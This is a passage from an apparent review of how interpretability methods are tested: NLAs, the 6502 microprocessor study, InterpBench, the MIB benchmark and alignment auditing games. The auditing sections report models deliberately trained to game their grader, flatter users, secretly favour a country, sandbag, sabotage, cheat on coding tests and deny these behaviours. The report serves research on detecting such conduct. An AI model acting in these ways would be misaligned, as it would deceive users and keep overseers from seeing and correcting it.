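Several tests can expose a description that merely sounds right, but each can miss a particular kind of error.

| Test | Expected result if the description is true | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Try new inputs from other sources, including ones that fit the label but do not resemble the top examples. | The unit responds to those that fit and not to the others. | The unit tracks something else that the new inputs also share. |
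| Change one fact in the input. | The description changes to match. | The model stores the fact but does not use it. |
| Change one fact in the description. | Reconstruction gets worse. | The fact is part of a private code. |
| Paraphrase the description. | Reconstruction hardly changes. | An ordinary word stands for something else. |
| Use an independent reconstructor. | Reconstruction stays good. | The general theme is right and the details are wrong. |
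| Offer a reader the true account and close rivals. | The reader picks the true account. | The model does not use what the account describes. |
| Change the activation. | The output changes as the description implies. | The change works through a route the model does not normally use. |

Denamganaï ran the test with close rivals on NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. Each true account of a conversation was ranked against fluent versions in which one or two claims were false. Scores were scaled so that 0 per cent was chance, measured with shuffled evidence, and 100 per cent was a perfect ranking. A language model that read the NLA's text scored 12 per cent for Qwen and about 25 per cent for Gemma, while the same model reading the conversation scored 92 to 100 per cent. An activation oracle's answers scored 19 per cent. For Qwen, readers of the NLA's text scored 58 to 74 per cent when they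 only had to identify which conversation an account described, so the text conveys the subject but loses the details.

An NLA would be most useful for facts that the conversation does not reveal, such as whether a hint in the prompt caused the model's answer. Denamganaï determined whether it had by running the models again without the hint. A linear probe could detect the hint's influence in the activation, so the information was present, but the NLA's verbaliser never mentioned the hint.

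Other hidden information does appear in the descriptions. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026), Qwen3-8B was nearly always more accurate at inferring a blogger's age group, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the original passage. This is good evidence that the descriptions can contain more than the model will state when asked. It does not show that the model uses the information, and the verbaliser may have inferred some of it.

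The same experiments give another reason not to judge NLAs by reconstruction. After the first 100 training steps, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less informative about a book's period and about methods for solving mathematical problems. Bazzani and Mossing also rewarded the verbaliser for claims that a language model judged true and penalised it for false ones. Fifty steps of this at the end of training made the checkable claims much more accurate. When they applied it throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged, so they said less that could be wrong.

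## Do the methods work on systems whose answers are known?

Researchers who study a trained language model rarely know its true mechanism, so they can't check an explanation against it. They can instead test their methods on a system that someone designed, or on a model in which someone planted a behaviour. If a method misses a mechanism that is known to be there, it doesn't reliably find that kind of mechanism in that kind of system. Success supports using the method on other models only to the extent that they resemble the test system. The same limit applies to tests of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on artificial data.

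### A microprocessor as a laboratory animal

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer. They used a simulation that tracks all 3,510 transistors as the chip starts one of three video games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall. Engineers already have a good explanation of this chip. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out with registers, which hold numbers, and an arithmetic unit, which consists of adders made from logic gates.

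They first disabled the transistors one at a time. Losing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and losing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 mattered to some games but not others, so a careless researcher could have claimed to have found a "Donkey Kong transistor". Donkey Kong can't start without that transistor, but only because the game needs the small job it does, such as part of an addition.

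Some transistors also switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn. Jonas and Kording showed five of these and knew that none was directly related to that brightness.

Another method, Granger causality, checks whether the past activity of one region helps predict the activity of another. It correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps the results of arithmetic. But in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers, and in Donkey Kong it reported a link between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

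For dimensionality reduction, they used non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes the activity as a sum of a few patterns with no negative values. They reduced the activity during Space Invaders to six components and compared these with 25 known signals. Two components matched the two phases of the chip's clock, and another matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Much of the chip's activity follows the clock, so almost any summary of that activity would probably pick up the clock signal. None of the components revealed the chip's instruction cycle or its division into registers and an arithmetic unit.

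Jonas and Kording conclude that the methods fell well short of a satisfying understanding of the chip. Their standard was the engineers' account, from the instruction cycle down to the logic gates, and no method recovered it. But they recorded only the start of each game, and they think they would have learned more from disabling transistors if the chip had been repeating a single operation. The study provides the strongest evidence against two inferences people draw from such methods: that a part needed for one task specialises in it, and that a part whose activity tracks a property helps to compute that property.

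### Networks built around a known program

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) made test systems much closer to language models. Their compiler, Tracr, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. One program computes the share of letters so far that are "x". For the input x, a, c, x, it gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

The compiled network holds 14 numbers for each letter, 12 of which describe the input. An MLP layer sets the thirteenth to 1 if the letter is "x" and to 0 otherwise. An attention head then averages those values over the letters so far and stores the result in the fourteenth. A researcher can therefore say in advance what a sound method should find. For example, changing the thirteenth number from 0 to 1 at the letter "a" should raise the final answer from 1/2 to 3/4.

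Such networks are unrealistically tidy. Most of their weights are zero, and each variable has its own direction, so a method could work on them and still fail on networks whose features overlap. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained ordinary-looking transformers to contain known circuits. Their collection, *InterpBench*, has 86 small models, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified circuit for the sentences about Mary and John.

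Gupta and colleagues started from a training method that assigns each step of a program to a part of the network. The method swaps matching values in both and rewards the network for giving the same answer as the program. Parts with no assigned step can still affect the output. Suppose a network should compute 3x + 2, and part A holds 3x as intended. Unassigned parts B and C both hold x, and the output is A + B − C + 2. Every answer is right, and every swap of A has the right effect, but swapping B alone changes the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore added a penalty for any change in the output when unassigned parts are swapped, and trained the 16 main models until they passed every check on both assigned and unassigned parts.

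Even so, the known answer depends on the type of ablation. Only the parts in the intended circuit mattered under swaps or mean ablation, but other parts also mattered under zero ablation. This is probably because the penalty allows an unassigned part to contribute a constant amount, which zero ablation removes.

Gupta and colleagues used the 16 models to compare methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which removes connections and measures the effect, beat a method that learns which components to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison based on circuits that people had worked out by hand found no clear difference between the two. Gupta and colleagues found no significant difference between ACDC and edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. They conclude that the latter is as good as ACDC on these tasks, but a test on 16 models could easily miss a moderate difference.

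Plain edge attribution patching did badly. Gupta and colleagues suggest that training the models to perfection had made their gradients very small, and this method relies on gradients. This explanation weakens their claim that a method which fails on these models will also fail on the largest language models, since the failure may be due to a quirk of the test models.

### Scores on a shared benchmark

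*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), lets researchers compare methods on the same tasks. Its first part tests methods for finding circuits. Only one of its five models, trained with the InterpBench method, has a known circuit. For that model, the benchmark uses AUROC to score how well a method distinguishes the circuit's connections from the others.

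For the others, the benchmark uses faithfulness, f. A circuit has f = 0 if it does no better than a model with everything ablated, and f = 1 if it scores the right answer above the wrong one by as much as the full model does. Mueller and colleagues measure f for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the connections to all of them, and plot it against size. The *circuit-model distance* (CMD) is the area between this curve and the line f = 1, so lower is better. The *circuit performance ratio* (CPR) is the area under the curve, so higher is better.

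| Method | Known circuit (AUROC) | GPT-2 (CMD) | Qwen 2.5 (CMD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Edge attribution patching, swapped activations | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Edge attribution patching, average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| The same with integrated gradients, swapped activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
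| Information flow routes, which involve no intervention | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

All these results are for the sentences about Mary and John. Exact patching had the best distance of any method on GPT-2 but did worse than random scores on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow. They also point out that it tests connections one at a time, so it can miss their joint effects.

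The better choice of activations also depends on the measure. Swapped activations give much better distances on GPT-2, but average activations do slightly better on the known circuit. The distance is biased toward swapped activations because the benchmark tests every circuit with them. Results from one small model aren't enough to determine which measure is right, but they do show that a low distance doesn't guarantee that a method has found the true connections.

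Later work has concentrated on the models without known circuits. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe eight new methods from three teams. The best distances came from a method that discards connections whose effects change sign between samples, and the best performance ratios came from one that averages several older methods. Arad and colleagues name no overall winner and report no score for any new method on the known circuit.

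The choice of measure matters because a circuit can overshoot. If f is 1.5 at every size, the performance ratio is 1.5, which looks excellent, but the distance is 0.5, the same as for a circuit that recovers only half of the preference. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) reports such a case across twelve combinations of model and task. A method called MAttr had a higher performance ratio than the paper's own JuntaLearner, mostly because of overshoot, but JuntaLearner did much better on distance, averaging about 0.24 against MAttr's 0.92.

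The benchmark's second part tests methods for finding a single variable. One possible algorithm for 17 + 25 carries a 1 to the tens column. If a researcher replaces that 1 with the 0 carried in 30 + 47, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The table shows the percentage of swaps that had the predicted result, averaged over layers.

| Where the method looks for the variable | Position of the right answer, Gemma 2 | City's continent, Llama 3.1 | Carried digit, Llama 3.1 | Carried digit, Gemma 2 |
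|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions trained for the variable | 76 | 75 | 54 | 31 |
| Single neurons | 63 | 68 | 47 | 33 |
| Principal components | 64 | 62 | 37 | 32 |
| SAE latents | 54 | 64 | 38 | 32 |
| The whole activation | 43 | 53 | 35 | 29 |

The first row comes from distributed alignment search, which has the advantage of learning its directions from the variable. Single neurons are a fairer comparison for SAEs, because the same program selected which latents or neurons to swap. SAE latents did no better than neurons, and usually did worse. This is good evidence against the claim that SAEs divide activations into more useful units than neurons, at least for the public SAEs and the variables tested.

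The results for the carried digit are hard to interpret because the answers in this part of the benchmark are hypotheses about real models. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the models may not use a carried digit, in which case a method that finds none is right. High scores can also be hard to interpret. In the shared task, two methods that were more flexible raised the score for the city's continent from 75 to 83 and 84, but Arad and colleagues warn that the more flexible of the two could find variables that the model does not contain.

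After finding a circuit, researchers still need to explain what its parts do. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that these benchmarks test only where a circuit is, and it uses InterpBench models to test whether AI agents can explain the parts. It also cites work showing that an agent can seem to succeed on a famous circuit because it has memorised the published explanation.

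### Searching for planted behaviour

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to behave in an undesirable way, and another tries to discover the behaviour without being told what it is. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave four teams a model that they had trained to seek high marks from the program that grades its answers, even against users' wishes. Three teams found the hidden objective. The fourth, which could only chat with the model, failed. The result doesn't show how much access to the model's internals helped, because the successful teams could also search the training data.

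Human teams can't repeat a game once they know the answer, so later exercises mostly use AI investigators. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an agent holding hundreds of conversations in parallel found seven of ten planted behaviours.

In *AuditBench*, the largest comparison of tools, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering the user or secretly favouring Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on invented documents that describe the behaviour. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each tool. It ended each run with ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and the run succeeded if any guess was right.

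| Tool added to ordinary chat | Needs the model's internals | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Many varied prompts: continue a text outside the chat format | No | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts: write the user's next message | No | 53.2% |
| Many varied prompts: continue an answer from given first words | No | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty by adding a direction to the activations | Yes | 22.3% |

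A helper model wrote the varied prompts, and the same three techniques gave no benefit when the investigator had to write its own. Five tools used the models' internals. They helped mainly on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, where they raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models given the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by about 4 percentage points. Activation oracles were among the best of these tools, while SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

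SAEs did help in individual cases. On one version of a model that is sceptical about laws to regulate AI, the investigator identified the behaviour in only 1 of 16 runs by chatting, but in 8 when SAE latents about AI policy guided its questions. On a model that cheats on programming tests, the SAE picked out latents about programming problems, but the investigator still asked only general questions and missed the behaviour. A tool can therefore find relevant evidence without improving the result, and a low score may be partly due to the investigator.

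Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the success rate does not count false alarms. Other games include harmless models to measure them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that a blinded team at first classified only one of five models correctly and flagged all three harmless ones. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two harmless models. Tossing a coin for each model would get all five right once in 32 attempts on average. But nobody had trained these saboteurs to hide their sabotage, so the result is weak evidence about models trained to hide it.

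### Is planted behaviour easier to find?

The usual objection to these games is that training a model to have one odd behaviour leaves traces that a naturally arising behaviour would not. Sheshadri and colleagues accept this as a limitation and cite evidence that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's activations.

Their own results support the objection. The best tool, which prompts the model to continue a text, succeeded about 85 per cent of the time on models trained on documents, but only about 31 per cent of the time on models trained on conversations. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour may respond to the prompt by writing more of them. Much of the tool's success therefore depends on how the researchers planted the behaviour. A behaviour that arose in ordinary training would not come with documents describing it.

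*How to train your model organism* (2026) looked for such effects in 163 models with planted biases. Among the models with a gender bias, an interpretability tool found less about the bias in those that had kept more of the original model's chat quality (rank correlation −0.40). One explanation is that clumsy training damages a model and makes the bias easier to find. But among the models with a racial bias, the bias was easier to find in those that were more accurate in their own domain (+0.49), so higher-quality training does not always make a bias harder to find.

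Planted behaviour can also be harder to find than natural behaviour, because researchers often train the model to deny it. Anthropic reports that its conversational agent also found behaviours in Claude 4 that nobody had planted, including a tendency to drift into a state of "spiritual bliss". But nobody knows how many natural behaviours the agent missed, so its success rate on them is unknown. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) therefore treats it as an open question whether a tool that helps with planted behaviour will help with natural behaviour.

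### Usefulness as a test

Some researchers test whether a method does a practical job better than simpler alternatives, which doesn't require knowing the true mechanism. SAEs have done poorly by this standard. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that ordinary linear probes detected harmful requests better than probes that used SAE latents, especially on kinds of request absent from the training data. The team then scaled back its work on SAEs.

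AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, compares ways of making a model write about a chosen concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than changing the model's activations, and SAEs were among the weaker methods. Mueller and colleagues consider their own SAE results consistent with this.

These comparisons refute the claim that SAEs are the best tool for those jobs, but they don't show that the latents fail to match the model's features. A latent could represent a concept well even though prompting is a better way to elicit it.

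By late 2025 the Google DeepMind team had made usefulness its main standard. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's move away from complete reverse-engineering and towards problems that matter directly for AI safety. It proposes measuring progress on "proxy tasks", which researchers can run now as stand-ins for the problems they care about. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, presents this in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* as a way to get feedback from today's models. He had already told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead, because the obstacles were too great to overcome before companies deploy very powerful systems.

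Critics reply that basic research often proves useful in ways nobody could have predicted. A commenter on *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict, before inventing their theories, how those theories would change the world. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, an online essay, similarly objects to judging tools by whether they improve a chosen measure.

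The comparison with Newton is a good argument against funding only work with an obvious use, but not against testing. Newton's mechanics made predictions about the planets that could have failed, regardless of its later uses. Likewise, a claim about a full mechanism can rule out certain results of an intervention long before the claim is useful.

A stronger reply is that a proxy task has the same weakness as a planted behaviour, because good results support a tool only as far as the proxy resembles the real problem. The lie detectors passed a test that looked useful, detecting instructed lies, but did little better than guessing on lies instilled by training. Someone who knew how the model produces a lie could have predicted where the detectors would fail. For now, this is a reason to want full mechanisms, not evidence that researchers can find them in large models.

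### Useful compared with what?

A practical test can also mislead if it lacks a null model. *Pando* (2026) shows how this can happen, using models that make yes-or-no decisions by a planted rule. Some of the models also output the true reason for each decision, some output no reason, and some output a false one based on information that the rule ignores. If a model outputs its rule when asked, an investigator can learn the rule without looking inside the model. An interpretability tool may then seem to help only because the investigator using it asked better questions. The paper proves a limit on how much a tool can add to what questioning has already revealed.

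AuditBench compares each tool with a baseline of ordinary chat. Two further controls would make its results easier to interpret. The first is a fixed list of ten guesses, written without contact with the models. If the list included flattery, self-promotion and agreeing with users' mistakes, it would match 3 of the 14 behaviours and score 21 per cent, almost as much as the investigator scored with honesty steering.

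The second is a dummy tool. The SAE latents about AI policy may have helped the investigator only by suggesting a topic to ask about, which a random list of topics could also have done. To check this, researchers could give the investigator latents from a model with a different planted behaviour and tell it that they come from the model under study. If these latents improve the investigator's success as much as the real ones do, the improvement is not evidence that the SAE revealed anything about the model under study.
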